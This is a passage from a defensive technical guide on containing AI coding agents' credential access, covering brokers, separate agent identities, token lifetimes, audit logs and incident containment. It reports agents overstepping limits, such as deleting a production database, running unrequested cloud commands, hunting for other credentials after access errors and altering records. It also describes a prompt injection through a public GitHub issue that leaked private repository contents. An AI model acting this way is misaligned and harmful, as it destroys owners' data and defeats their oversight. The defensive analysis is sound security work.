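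*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) explains that an agent holding a bearer credential can both use it and reveal it. A broker prevents the agent from revealing it. After an incident, the owner then has good reason to think that the agent may have used the credential but never read or sent it. Replacing the credential may be unnecessary, though the owner still has to find out what the agent did with it.

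An agent can still misuse a credential that a broker holds for it. If PocketOS had put its token in a broker that forwarded any request to Railway, the broker would have authenticated the deletion request. In July 2026 the security company Noma Labs demonstrated a similar weakness in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. Its researchers posted a public issue (a message about a software project) with instructions for the agent that would read it. Without any stolen credentials, they got the agent to fetch a file from a private repository it was allowed to read and publish the contents in a comment.

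Brokers can reduce such misuse by giving agents less access. *SUDP* (2026) proposes that the user authorise one operation at a time. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tested a broker of about 160 lines of code, which issues short-lived tokens that cover only part of the user's rights and work only for the agent that received them. Four attacks, including token theft and a confused deputy, succeeded against an ordinary setup but failed against the broker. The test shows that the broker works in the scenario its designers built, but a hijacked agent could still do anything its token allowed.

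The service should enforce narrow permissions as well. When a broker receives a request to delete volume 4182, it may not have the information to tell whether the volume belongs to testing or production. The service has that information, so if the volume is in production and the credential covers only the test environment, the service refuses the request even when the broker's rules are wrong.

### A separate identity for the agent

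It is hard to limit an agent's permissions when it uses the developer's accounts, because the developer needs broad permissions. If the agent has its own account at each service, that account can have fewer permissions, and the developer can block it without locking out anyone else. The service's log also records whether the agent or the developer acted.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid credential isn't enough to authorize an agent's action. The right person must also have delegated that action for that task. If the agent borrows the developer's token, the service can't check for this delegation, because the agent's requests are identical to the developer's.

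Separate accounts take extra work to administer, and some services may charge for them or offer only coarse permissions, so it is reasonable to start with the services where a mistake would do the most harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that an agent never be able to create new credentials or to change or delete backups. An agent that can create credentials could undo every other limit, and one that can alter backups could make the damage permanent.

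A separate account may still use a bearer token, which works for anyone who copies it. Several designs tie the token to a key that never leaves a protected place. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes a scheme in which a service can send the agent a random string to sign, and a copied token fails without the matching key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes an equivalent of passkeys for agents, with the key held in hardware. Services would have to adopt these proposals, which also share the broker's limit, since a manipulated agent can sign harmful requests with its own key.

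### The example laptop after two changes

The developer's first change is to run the agent in a container. It starts with a fresh copy of the repository, which leaves out the .env file because the company never uploads it. A test database with invented customers runs inside, and the network rules allow only GitHub, downloads from the package registry and the model provider. The developer passes in the GitHub token so that the agent can propose its change. Six of the seven credentials are now out of reach, but the agent also has its model login:

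```
GitHub token → all repositories → build server → deployment key → production
model login  → paid use of the model
```

The agent can still reach the customer records, because its one remaining token gives it access to the build server and, from there, to production. Counting the credentials that the container removed would have made the agent's access seem more limited than it is.

Second, the developer gives the agent its own GitHub account and puts that account's token, along with the model login, in a broker outside the container. The account can read one repository, add branches to it and propose changes. GitHub blocks it from changing the main branch without a colleague's approval. The developer also sets the build server to withhold the deployment key when testing unapproved branches, because the agent could otherwise write a test that prints the key.

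```
agent's GitHub account, through the broker → branches of one repository → a colleague's review
model login, through the broker            → paid use of the model, up to a limit
```

The agent could still fill the repository with useless branches, disclose the code it reads or propose a harmful change that the reviewer overlooks. It can't investigate faults that appear only in production, so the developer has to do that. All seven original credentials remain on the laptop for the developer's use, and any other program in the developer's account can still reach them. If one of those programs copies the cloud key, the copy will work until somebody revokes the key.

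## Short-lived credentials

The cloud key on the example laptop has no expiry date, so a stolen copy could work for years. A short-lived credential expires within minutes or hours, even if nobody notices the theft. This helps less if the thief or the agent can get a new credential, or can do damage before the old one expires.

### A cloud role session

A role is a named set of permissions with no permanent key of its own. AWS's *AssumeRole*, a page of Amazon's cloud documentation, describes how a user or program obtains a session in one:

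1. An administrator writes two policies for the role. The trust policy lists who may assume the role, and the permissions policy lists what they can then do.
2. A developer's tool, which already has some credential, asks Amazon's token service for a session. It can request a duration and attach a session policy with narrower permissions.
3. The token service checks the request against the trust policy, which may also require a code from the developer's second-factor device.
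4. The service returns an access key ID, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time.
5. The tool signs its requests with the secret key and includes the session token. Amazon refuses requests made after the expiry time.

The session has only the permissions that both the role's policy and the session policy allow. If the role can read and delete storage volumes but the session policy allows only reading, an agent with that session can't delete a volume. Someone has to request the narrow session before the agent starts, because an agent that can assume the role itself can leave out the session policy.

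Anyone who copies the key ID, the secret key and the session token can sign requests from another computer until the session expires.

### A token exchanged for a signed identity

In the steps above, the tool needed one credential to get another. Software that runs in a cloud or on a build server can often avoid this by using a workload identity, a signed statement from the platform about which program is running. OpenID Connect (OIDC) is a widely used standard for such statements. A build job that deploys to Amazon's cloud would use it like this:

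1. An administrator registers the build platform with Amazon as an identity provider and specifies in the role's trust policy which repository's jobs may use the role.
2. When a job starts, the platform gives it a signed token that identifies the platform, the job and the service that should accept the token.
3. The job sends this token to Amazon's token service.
4. The service verifies the signature with the platform's public key and compares the token's contents with the trust policy.
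5. The service returns a role session like the one above.

The job never holds a permanent cloud key. Someone who copies the platform's token before it expires can make the same exchange, however.

SPIFFE is a standard for giving identities to running software, and SPIRE is a program that implements it. A SPIRE helper program on each machine must first prove which machine it is on. SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE* describes one way to do this, in which an administrator starts the helper with a join token from the SPIRE server. The server validates the token and issues an identity document, which it keeps renewing. When a program on that machine requests an identity, SPIRE checks properties of the program's process before issuing one.

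A program needs a credential to get a credential, a problem Surapani and colleagues call the bootstrap paradox. They recommend that the starting identity prove only which program is running, and that a separate check decide what the program may do for a particular user. Otherwise the starting identity becomes a master key. *Agent Authenticator* points out that workload identity also suits laptops less well than cloud servers.

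### An SSH certificate

Ordinary SSH access depends on a list of public keys on each server, and a key works until someone removes it from the list. A certificate replaces the list with a signed permission that can expire:

1. A company creates a signing key, called a certificate authority, and configures its servers to trust it.
2. The developer's computer generates a pair of keys and sends the public one to an issuing service, where the developer logs in.
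3. The service signs a certificate that contains the public key, the accounts it may be used for and an expiry time.
4. When the developer connects, the SSH program presents the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
5. The server checks the company's signature, the account and the time.

The certificate doesn't need to be kept secret because it is useless without the private key. Its expiry prevents new logins but normally doesn't close connections that are already open. An agent that connected a minute before expiry could therefore keep working on the server for hours unless the server also limits session length.

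### Current lifetimes

AWS publishes the limits for its temporary credentials. Its *Login credentials provider* gives the limits for `aws login`, a command for developers' own computers. The SPIRE default comes from an earlier edition of SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*.

| Credential | Default lifetime | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| AWS role session, with or without OIDC | 1 hour | 12 hours, or a lower limit set for the role |
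| AWS role session obtained from another role session | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| AWS session token for a user with a permanent key | 12 hours | 36 hours |
| `aws login` credentials | 15 minutes | 15 minutes each, with renewal for up to 12 hours |
| SPIFFE identity from SPIRE | 1 hour | Set by the operator |
| OpenSSH certificate | No expiry | Set by the issuer |

AWS doesn't issue role sessions shorter than 15 minutes. OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, signs certificates without an expiry time unless the issuer sets one, so a company that uses SSH certificates may still have credentials that never expire.

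NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour, and less for riskier resources. There is no agreed best lifetime. Users, operators and security experts disagreed when AARC consulted them for its research computing guideline, *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes* (2026).

### How long a stolen copy works

If a credential lasts for a time L and someone is equally likely to copy it at any moment during that time, the copy remains valid for L/2 on average. That is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 45 days for a key that its owner replaces every 90 days, which is more than two thousand times as long.

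The result depends on the agent copying the token at a random moment. Many tools renew a token before it expires. If a tool replaces a one-hour token after 30 minutes, its current token has between 30 and 60 minutes left, and a copy lasts 45 minutes on average. An agent that requests a new token and copies it immediately gets the full hour.

The owner may also revoke the credential first. If that happens at a time R after the theft, and R is no longer than L, the copy works on average for

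R − R² / (2L)

If R is longer than L, the copy has already expired and the mean is again L/2. PocketOS's founder raised the alarm within ten minutes, while METR took about three weeks to notice its stolen key. The table compares these two response times.

| Time until the owner revokes it | One-hour token | 90-day key |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About 9 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| 3 weeks | 30 minutes | About 18.5 days |
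| Never | 30 minutes | 45 days |

A short lifetime matters most when nobody notices that a credential has been stolen, and makes little difference when the owner reacts within minutes. It also matters when a service can't cancel a token it has already issued. IDPro, an association of identity specialists, recommends that organisations without real-time revocation choose lifetimes with particular care.

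### Renewal and master keys

These averages apply to a copy of one credential. They don't apply to an agent that can keep getting new ones.

Amazon introduced `aws login` in November 2025, and AWS (2025) presented it as a way to avoid permanent access keys. The developer logs in through a browser and receives credentials that last 15 minutes. The command-line tool renews them automatically for up to 12 hours. By default, it stores the credentials and the refresh token used to renew them in a file in the developer's home directory.

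If someone copies the 15-minute credentials at a random moment, the copy works for 7.5 minutes on average. But an agent that runs under the developer's account can use the tool to renew the credentials until the login expires. If the agent starts at a random moment in a 12-hour login, it has 6 hours on average, or 48 times as long. A thief who copies everything the tool needs for renewal may have as long on another computer.

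A permanent key on the same disk is worse. Many developers use one to request role sessions, and an agent that finds it can request any number of them. The private key of an SSH certificate authority is equally dangerous, because whoever has it can sign certificates for any account the authority covers.

The NIST draft describes a much larger attack of this kind, in which intruders used a stolen signing key to forge tokens for several government agencies' e-mail systems and took more than 60,000 e-mails from one agency. Short token lifetimes do little to stop an attacker who can forge new tokens, so NIST also recommends replacing signing keys, at least every 30 days where a cloud provider's customers share one. It recommends keeping the keys in special hardware for all but low-risk systems.

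On a workstation, the practical solution is to keep refresh tokens and permanent keys outside the agent's container or account. A separate program, such as a credential broker, can renew the session and pass only the current credential to the agent until the task ends. During the task, the agent still has continuous access, and an intruder on the same machine, such as METR's, would have it too.

### Fast damage and broad permissions

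PocketOS's agent deleted the production database in about nine seconds. If the token it used had lasted 15 minutes and the agent had found it at a random point in that time, the chance of the token expiring during the deletion would have been about 1%. With a one-hour token, the chance would have been about 0.25%. A lifetime short enough to prevent the deletion reliably would also have prevented ordinary work.

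A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it covers. The service checks scope on every request, regardless of the token's age, so a 12-hour token that can only read one public repository is safer than a 15-minute token that can delete every database.

A short-lived token with broad permissions can also be used to create access that outlasts it, such as a new permanent key. AWS partly prevents this by blocking the session tokens that a user gets with a permanent key from managing users and keys, unless the user also supplied a second factor. An ordinary role session has no such built-in limit, so the role's own policies have to forbid those actions.

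Limiting a credential's scope also gives only partial protection. Surapani and colleagues give the example of `email.send`, a permission that doesn't specify the recipient or the content, so an agent given it to send one report to one colleague can send anything to anyone. Rich Authorization Requests, a newer extension of the OAuth authorisation standard, lets a program ask for more specific permissions, but the service has to support them. Even a narrow permission can allow serious damage if the resource it covers is valuable.

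### Credentials bound to a key

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an IETF standard from 2023, ties an OAuth token to a private key:

1. The program that wants a token generates a pair of keys and proves to the issuer that it holds the private one.
2. The issuer ties the token to a fingerprint of the public key.
3. For each request, the program signs a small proof that contains the type of request, its address, the time and a unique number.
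4. The service checks that the proof fits the request and that its key matches the token.

A thief with only the token can't sign the proof. But if the private key is in an ordinary file beside the token, the thief can copy both. A security chip, such as the Trusted Platform Module in many PCs or the Secure Enclave in Macs, prevents this by generating the private key and signing with it, but never releasing it.

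A program on the same computer can still ask the chip for a signature. *Agent Authenticator* explains that most desktop operating systems can't certify which process made the request. It proposes a daemon that would run outside the agent's account and sign only for processes it had started, but an administrator could defeat this software check. The design had no full implementation as of November 2026.

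Asking a person to approve every signature would prevent silent misuse, but an agent may need hundreds of signatures an hour. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about agent identity, warns that frequent requests teach people to click "allow" without thinking. A manipulated agent can still sign harmful requests with its own key.

Binding a credential to a key that can't leave the computer's chip makes an incident easier to contain, because misuse then requires access to that computer. Stopping the agent and any other intruder there normally ends the misuse. However, an attacker could use the key to sign proofs in advance, then take them away and use them later. Services can block this by requiring each proof to include a fresh random value that they supply.

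### Proposed standards for agent identity

Most of these techniques were designed for people or conventional software. In 2025 and 2026 several organisations proposed ways to adapt them to AI agents, but none had finished a standard for agent identity by late 2026.

In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published the white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025). The paper concluded that existing OAuth standards work well when an agent operates within one organisation while its user is present, but less well across organisations or when the agent continues without the user. It recommended that an agent act on a user's behalf under its own identity instead of impersonating the user. It also warned that agents operating a browser or desktop bypass the usual controls on APIs. The paper is not a technical specification.

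The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops internet standards from drafts that anyone may submit. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho (2026) proposed combining OAuth with WIMSE, the IETF's project on identities for running software, without defining a new protocol. In April, *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) described the proposal as an individual submission with unfinished security sections. By November, the proposal was still a work in progress, but *Agent Authenticator* cited it as AIMS, with a file name in the form the IETF uses for drafts that a working group has adopted.

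Huawei made a separate proposal in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), and this version is due to expire on 1 September 2026. WIMSE itself is unfinished. API Evangelist, a site that tracks API standards, counted eight revisions of the WIMSE architecture draft since April 2024 and found no published standard.

Another IETF draft, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, is closer to everyday use. It lets a company's login system decide which applications an agent may reach, and some login-system providers have adopted it before it is finished.

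From February to April 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) invited comments on a possible project. NIST has since released a summary of the replies. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), still leaves open whether the agency will build a demonstration. Comments on the initial public draft of NIST's document on tokens, which isn't specific to AI agents, closed in January 2026.

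An owner can use OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE now instead of waiting for a dedicated agent standard, which may take a long time. These existing standards support short-lived credentials and separate identities, although they can't express everything a user might want to delegate.

### What short lifetimes cost

If the issuer goes down, programs stop working as their credentials expire. Suppose every program renews its one-hour token after 30 minutes. When an outage begins, each token has between 30 and 60 minutes left, so an outage of less than half an hour interrupts none of them. A two-hour outage stops each program for between 60 and 90 minutes. With 15-minute tokens renewed halfway, interruptions begin after seven and a half minutes.

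AWS customers can switch to a token service in another region if the usual one is unreachable, and AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* states that credentials from any region work globally. An owner may also want an emergency credential for repairs during an outage. It should be stored where no agent can reach it, because it is the kind of permanent key that short-lived credentials are meant to replace.

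Short-lived credentials can also expire during a long task. AWS explains that users of `aws login` must log in again when the session reaches its limit, which is at most 12 hours. An agent left to migrate data overnight may therefore stop with only some of the records moved. South recommends secure ways to refresh tokens during long tasks without giving the agent more access than it needs. The person who sets up the task can also divide it into steps that are safe to interrupt.

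Expiry might even provoke the behaviour it is meant to limit. Several of the recorded incidents began with an access error, and an expired token produces the same kind of error. The software around the agent can reduce this risk by renewing the token itself, or by pausing the task and notifying the user.

Some services and tools don't support short-lived credentials. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Even `aws login` doesn't work with some of Amazon's programming libraries, including older versions for Java and JavaScript. In such cases, a broker can keep a static key away from the agent, but a copy stolen from the broker would work until someone revoked it.

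Engineers who find the scheme inconvenient may work around it, for instance by setting every session to the maximum length or saving a permanent token in a project file. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy controls drive people to run unregistered agents. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. The NIST post argues that, at least for consumers, the secure option has to be the easy one to use.

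`aws login` is promising on that measure, because one command and a browser login replace the work of creating and storing a key. But if the developer left the old key active on the example laptop, `aws login` would add a second way into the cloud account. The exposure falls only once the developer has moved everything off the old key and revoked it.

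## Audit logs that support recovery

After a credential expires, its owner still has to find out what happened while it was valid. The person responding to an incident has four questions and needs more than one record to answer them all.

| Question | Where to look first | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which secrets did the agent read? | The session transcript, then the operating system's process and file events | Files that a script opened, and values a program inherited |
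| Where did the secrets go? | Network records from a firewall, proxy or credential broker | The contents of encrypted traffic |
| What did anyone do with them? | The log of the service that accepts the credential | Read requests, and whether the agent or the user acted |
| What existed before each change? | File edits in the transcript, version control and backups | Anything that a command overwrote without displaying it |

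### The session transcript

A session transcript is the saved exchange between the user, the model and its tools. Claude Code writes one to the user's home directory for each session. According to Anthropic, it contains everything that passes through a tool, such as file contents and command output. If the agent opened an .env file with its file-reading tool, any passwords in that file will be in the transcript. According to a copy of the release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.193*, that version added the reasons the program's automatic checker refused an action, so a responder can also see what the agent tried to do but was refused.

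The biggest gap in the transcript is what happens inside programs that the agent starts. Suppose the agent runs a script, `sync.py`, which opens the cloud tool's settings file, uses the key it finds and prints "done". The transcript contains the command and "done", but no record that the script used the key. If the agent wrote the script during the session, the responder can probably read its code in the transcript. A script that came with the repository or an installed package may have changed since the agent ran it.

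Claude Code gives many sessions a scratchpad, a folder for temporary files such as helper scripts. The operating system may clear it when the computer restarts, so a responder should copy it first.

### Process, file and network events

The operating system can record actions that are missing from the transcript. Linux's audit system, Windows's object-access auditing and Apple's Endpoint Security interface can all report which process opened a file. Somebody has to set this up beforehand and choose which files to watch, since recording every file access would produce too many entries. The list of credentials on the machine is a good starting point for choosing those files.

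Process events show which program started which, so a responder can trace a file access back to the agent's shell or to the user's own terminal. But file events don't record tokens a program inherits in environment variables or keys it uses through ssh-agent.

Network records show where the laptop connected and how much data it sent. Most traffic is encrypted, so the records usually don't show the contents, and a secret sent to an ordinary site such as GitHub may look like normal work. A proxy or broker that decrypts requests can record their contents.

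In an invented incident on the example laptop, before its owner isolated the agent, the records might fit together like this:

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Transcript | The agent runs `python sync.py` |
| 14:02:11 | Process events | The agent's shell starts Python |
| 14:02:12 | File events | That Python process opens the cloud tool's settings file |
| 14:02:14 | Cloud provider's log | The cloud key lists the company's storage folders |
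| 14:02:15 | Network record | The laptop receives 40 MB from the cloud storage service |

From the transcript alone, the responder would know only that a script ran. The file event raises the key's exposure level to "read", and the provider's log raises it to "used". The 40 MB suggests that the script also downloaded files, although the provider's log records no download. To line up the entries, the responder needs to know each system's clock error and time zone.

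### Defaults and delays at AWS and GitHub

Amazon's cloud log, CloudTrail, distinguishes management events, such as creating a server, from data events, such as downloading or deleting a stored file. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that CloudTrail doesn't record data events by default and charges extra for them. The owner also has to select which types of resource to log. With the default settings, an agent could copy or delete every file in a storage folder without leaving an entry for any of them.

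GitHub's default retention periods cause trouble mainly when someone discovers an incident late. According to GitHub's *What are audit logs?*, GitHub keeps most events in a company's log for 180 days but keeps Git events, which include copying a repository and uploading changes to it, for only seven. In an intrusion that went unnoticed for three weeks, like METR's, GitHub would have discarded any Git events from the first two weeks.

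| Record | On by default? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code transcripts | Yes | 30 days, unless the user changes the setting |
| AWS management events | Yes | Recent events only, unless the owner has them copied to storage |
| AWS data events | No | As long as the owner stores them |
| GitHub audit events | Yes | 180 days |
| GitHub Git events | Yes | 7 days |
| GitHub Copilot sessions | No | 48 hours through GitHub's API, or as long as the owner stores a copy |

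The last row refers to session streaming, which GitHub announced in *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). The feature lets some large customers collect the prompts, responses and tool calls of GitHub's Copilot agents, including those that run in a programmer's editor or terminal, but it doesn't cover other companies' agents.

Provider logs also arrive late. CloudTrail typically delivers an entry about five minutes after the request, but AWS does not guarantee this time, according to *Working with CloudTrail log files*. Tracebit, a security company, measured the delay and found the five-minute figure accurate. AWS quoted 15 minutes until March 2023. An alarm based on such a log would have come too late to stop PocketOS's agent. The delay can also mislead a responder who checks the log a minute after revoking a key and finds nothing, so it is worth checking again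 later.

Turning on a log after an incident doesn't recover earlier events. GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* describes how a company can keep Git events beyond the seven-day limit by continuously copying its log to outside storage. The copying starts on the day the company enables it. Including API requests requires a separate setting, which covers only the requests that GitHub considers relevant to security.

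Claude Code can also send a running record of its activity to an outside server, but users have to turn this on. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, explains that by default the exported record leaves out the user's prompts and the details of each tool call. With these settings, the owner can see that a tool ran and whether it succeeded, but not which file it opened.

Network restrictions can also interfere with logging. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office tasks, exports its logs from inside a virtual machine. Anthropic warns that the virtual machine silently drops them if the network rules don't allow the log server's address. Anyone who restricts an agent's network access should run a test session and check that its log entries reach the server.

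### Telling the agent from the user

When an agent uses its user's login, the service's log usually can't show whether the user or the agent acted. South calls this an auditability gap and suggests putting two identities in each token, one for the user who delegated the task and one for the agent that carried it out. A standard field called `act`, short for actor, can hold the agent's identity.

*Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an incident on a work laptop in which an agent helping with design work used an engineer's existing AWS login to run commands that nobody had asked for. A gateway from the company HYPR blocked the commands. If they had gone through, AWS would presumably have recorded them as the engineer's. HYPR's chief executive told the story at the launch of a product that addresses this problem, so it doesn't show how often such incidents happen.

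AWS has a partial remedy. It runs MCP servers through which agents can use its cloud, and it adds the server's name to the log entry for each resulting request. Callers can't forge the name. But AWS acknowledges that an agent with a command line can bypass the server. If the agent runs `aws s3 rm` to delete a stored file, the request uses the developer's credentials and its log entry doesn't name a server. By default, the logs omit both requests made through the server and direct deletions of stored files, because both count as data events.

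Companies that run their own MCP servers have to add the mark themselves by tagging the role session when the server starts it. The tag appears in the log entry for the start of the session, and the responder uses the session's name to find the later requests. This works only if nobody has altered the server's code.

GitHub's audit log marks the actions of its own Copilot agents. *Audit log events for agents* lists fields for whether an agent acted, which session it was in and who started it. If another company's agent used the developer's token, the log would probably show its actions as the developer's.

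Even without such marks, a company can search GitHub's log for everything done with one token. The log stores a hash of the token, a fingerprint that can't practically be turned back into the token itself. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* explains how to calculate the hash and search for it. The calculation requires the original token, so it makes sense to do it before deleting the last copy. The simplest command includes the token as text, which the shell may save in its history.

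Searching the audit log by token hash finds the actions taken with that token, but if the agent and the user shared it, the search can't show which of them took each action. The responder can compare the log's timestamps with the agent's transcript and the laptop's process events, though two actions in the same minute may be impossible to tell apart. Giving the agent a separate identity avoids most of this work.

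### Protecting logs from changes

An agent that runs in the user's account can normally change or delete its own transcript. It might do so by accident while clearing disk space, or because it followed an attacker's instructions. Models have also altered records in tests.

In July 2026 Anthropic updated auto mode, Claude Code's automatic permission system, with a rule that blocks tampering with session transcripts. *Claude Code v2.1.204 to v2.1.205 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) dates the release to 8 July. Anthropic also changed the notices that Claude Code generates when a background task finishes to state that no human has given input, so that the agent doesn't act on an approval that somebody, or the model itself, has made up in the transcript.

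The rule makes casual tampering less likely but can't guarantee an intact transcript. Auto mode misses some actions, and other programs in the account can still write to the file, so a copy outside the account is safer.

The program that sends log entries should be able to add to the outside storage but not read or delete what is there. GitHub, for instance, needs only permission to upload files to stream its log to Amazon's storage. An upload can still replace a file of the same name, so the owner should also turn on versioning, which keeps the replaced copy.

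The company should store the logs in a separate cloud account. If they were in its production account, an agent that found the example laptop's cloud key might be able to delete them or turn off logging.

Even separate storage benefits from a check for tampering. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is the function that calculates the fingerprint, or hash. If someone changes entry 5, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Someone who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate them all, so the owner also needs a signature or an outside copy of the latest hash.

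AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes a chain of this kind:

1. CloudTrail calculates a hash of each log file it delivers.
2. Every hour, it writes a digest file with the hashes of that hour's log files and the signature of the previous digest.
3. It signs the new digest with a private key.
4. To check the logs, the owner runs a command that verifies the newest digest with the matching public key, compares the hashes and then works backwards through the earlier digests.
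5. If a digest is missing or invalid, the command reports the period it can't validate.

AWS turns on the digests by default for logs set up through its website, but command-line users have to enable them. Even with digests on, nobody learns of tampering until someone runs the check. The digest chain can't restore a deleted entry, and a valid entry proves only that someone used a credential, not who used it.

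### Secrets and private data in the logs

A transcript that shows which password an agent read usually contains the password. Claude Code's transcripts are plain text, and only the operating system's file permissions protect them. A later agent session in the same account could find a secret in an old transcript, even if the user has moved the original file out of reach. Users can block the agent from reading the transcript folder, as they would the SSH folder.

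The usual way to keep sensitive values out of a log is to redact them before they are written. Redacting too much makes the log useless for recovery. If it omits all the details of a tool call, the responder can't tell an agent that opened a private key from one that opened a style sheet. A better entry would keep the file's path and replace the secret with a hash, so that the owner can search the log for the secret without storing another usable copy. For short passwords, the hash should also depend on a separate key, because an attacker could otherwise guess passwords until one matched. Redaction tools detect secrets largely by their format, so they may miss a password that has an unusual format or that a script has encoded.

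Retention involves a similar compromise. Anthropic suggests shortening the 30-day period to reduce exposure, and users can stop Claude Code from writing transcripts. But a user who kept transcripts for only seven days would have no transcripts from the start of an intrusion like METR's. One option is to keep full transcripts for a month or two and a reduced record, with times, file paths and hashes, for a year.

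Logs can also contain customers' data, employees' conversations and private documents. AWS says that CloudTrail's entry for a call to the main AWS MCP server includes an exact copy of the request's parameters. A company should let only the few people who investigate incidents read the full records, and it should log their access.

A software update can change what a log contains. Starting with version 2.1.193, Claude Code deployments that already exported users' prompts also began exporting the model's responses, unless someone turned this off. The responses may include text from files that the prompts only named.

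### What a missing entry means

A responder may check every log and find no sign that the agent read a particular key. The more likely it is that a read would have been logged, the more reassuring this is.

Suppose that, before looking at the logs, the owner puts the chance that the agent read the key at 30%. The logs cover 80% of the ways to read it, weighted by how likely the agent was to use each one. There are two ways to end up with no entry:

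- The agent read the key in a way the logs don't cover: 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06.
- The agent didn't read the key: 0.70.

The total chance of finding no entry is 0.76, so the chance that the agent read the key anyway is 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8%. In general, if p is the chance beforehand and c is the share of ways that the logs cover, the chance that remains is

p × (1 − c) / (1 − p × c)

With 50% coverage, it would be about 18%. With 95%, it would be about 2%.

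The calculation holds only if the logs were working and nobody changed them. A 10% chance that logging had failed completely lowers the effective coverage from 80% to 72% and raises the remaining chance to about 11%. A gap in the log during the session should raise the estimate further, especially if the agent could have caused it.

Both starting figures are guesses. The owner can improve the coverage figure by putting a fake key on the laptop, reading it in every way they can think of (such as through the agent's own tool, a script or an environment variable), and checking which attempts appear in the logs. The result will probably overstate coverage, because the owner can't test methods they haven't thought of.

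If the 8% chance for one key applied independently to all seven credentials on the example laptop, the chance that the agent had read at least one would be about 44%. In practice the chances are related, since a script that collects one credential may well collect the others, so the true figure would lie between 8% and 44%. Whether to replace a key at such odds depends on what it opens and how much trouble replacing it would cause.

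## Containing the incident

Containing an incident means preventing further damage, and it comes before repair. For an agent on a workstation, a sensible order for the first hours is:

1. Stop the agent and its background tasks.
2. Cut the computer's network connection but leave the computer on.
3. Save the transcript and logs.
4. Move to a clean machine.
5. Revoke the credentials that can do the most harm.
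6. Look for access that the agent created.
7. Replace the other exposed credentials.

This order assumes that no data is leaving and that no outsider seems to have a credential yet.

### Stopping the agent and saving the evidence

A running agent can do more damage within seconds, and it may react to the later steps. For example, revoking a token while the agent is still working would cause an access error, and in several recorded incidents such an error led an agent to search for other credentials.

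Closing the agent's window may leave its scripts and sub-agents running, so the owner should check the process list for anything the agent started. The owner also needs to stop cloud sessions and jobs on other machines separately. On macOS and Linux, `kill -STOP` pauses a process and keeps its memory, which an ordinary `kill` would discard. Asking the agent to stop is less reliable because it gives the model another turn to act.

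Disconnecting the computer from the network limits the harm from any process the owner missed. Turning off Wi-Fi and unplugging the cable preserves the contents of memory, including environment variables, unlocked keys and scripts that were never saved to disk, which shutting down would erase. If the agent runs on a rented server, the owner has to block its traffic in the hosting provider's firewall.

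Next, the owner can copy the transcript to an external drive, since it helps to show which credentials to revoke first. The scratchpad, local logs, shell history and list of running processes can be copied there too. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, NIST's general guide (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), also recommends recording what the responders do, because it may otherwise be hard to tell their changes from the agent's.

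Copying these files should take minutes. Once the agent has stopped and the laptop is offline, the main remaining danger is a credential that still works or a job still running on another machine. METR's intruder used roughly $300 in credits every 15 minutes on average. A thief with PocketOS's token could have done far more damage in that time.

### Revoking from a clean machine

A clean machine has never run the agent and doesn't share the laptop's browser profile or synchronised settings. A phone is enough for many services. If the owner created a new password on the affected laptop, a program left there could copy it.

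The owner should first revoke credentials that can create other credentials, because whoever holds one could make a new key each time the owner revokes one. Credentials that can delete data or backups come next, followed by those that can open private data or spend money. On the example laptop, the developer would start with the cloud key and the mail session, which receives password resets. The developer would then revoke the GitHub token, because it gives access to production through the build server.

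Revoking a credential can take minutes, while replacing it may take much longer because every program that uses it needs the new one. Some revocations cause an outage. If the developer disabled the production database password, the shop, the billing service and the reporting service would stop. As long as nothing suggests the password left the laptop, the developer could limit the database to connections from known servers and change the password later.

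Responders make the urgent revocations first because someone with a powerful credential could keep creating access while they search for it. They then search for new access before replacing the remaining credentials, because an intruder who still has a way in could steal the replacements too.

### When to change the order

- **Data is leaving now.** Cut the network first, which takes seconds, and then stop the agent.
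- **An outsider may have a credential.** Revoke it at once from another device, and save the evidence afterwards.
- **A remote service is deleting data.** Contact the host immediately, since cutting the laptop's connection doesn't cancel a request that the host has accepted. The host may be able to recover the data only for a limited time.
- **A local program is destroying files and won't stop.** Switch the computer off and accept the loss of its memory.

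Two people can work in parallel, one at the laptop and the other revoking credentials elsewhere.

Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a vendor blog post, lists revoking the tokens as the first step. This suits an agent on a company server if the company issued all the agent's tokens and can cancel them together. On a workstation, the owner often doesn't know at first which credentials the agent found.

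Nelson and colleagues mention that some organisations move an attacker into a sandbox to observe them, but warn that the attacker could compromise other systems during the delay. They advise consulting the legal department first. Watching an agent is usually less useful, because its transcript already records many of its actions.

### Revocation by credential type

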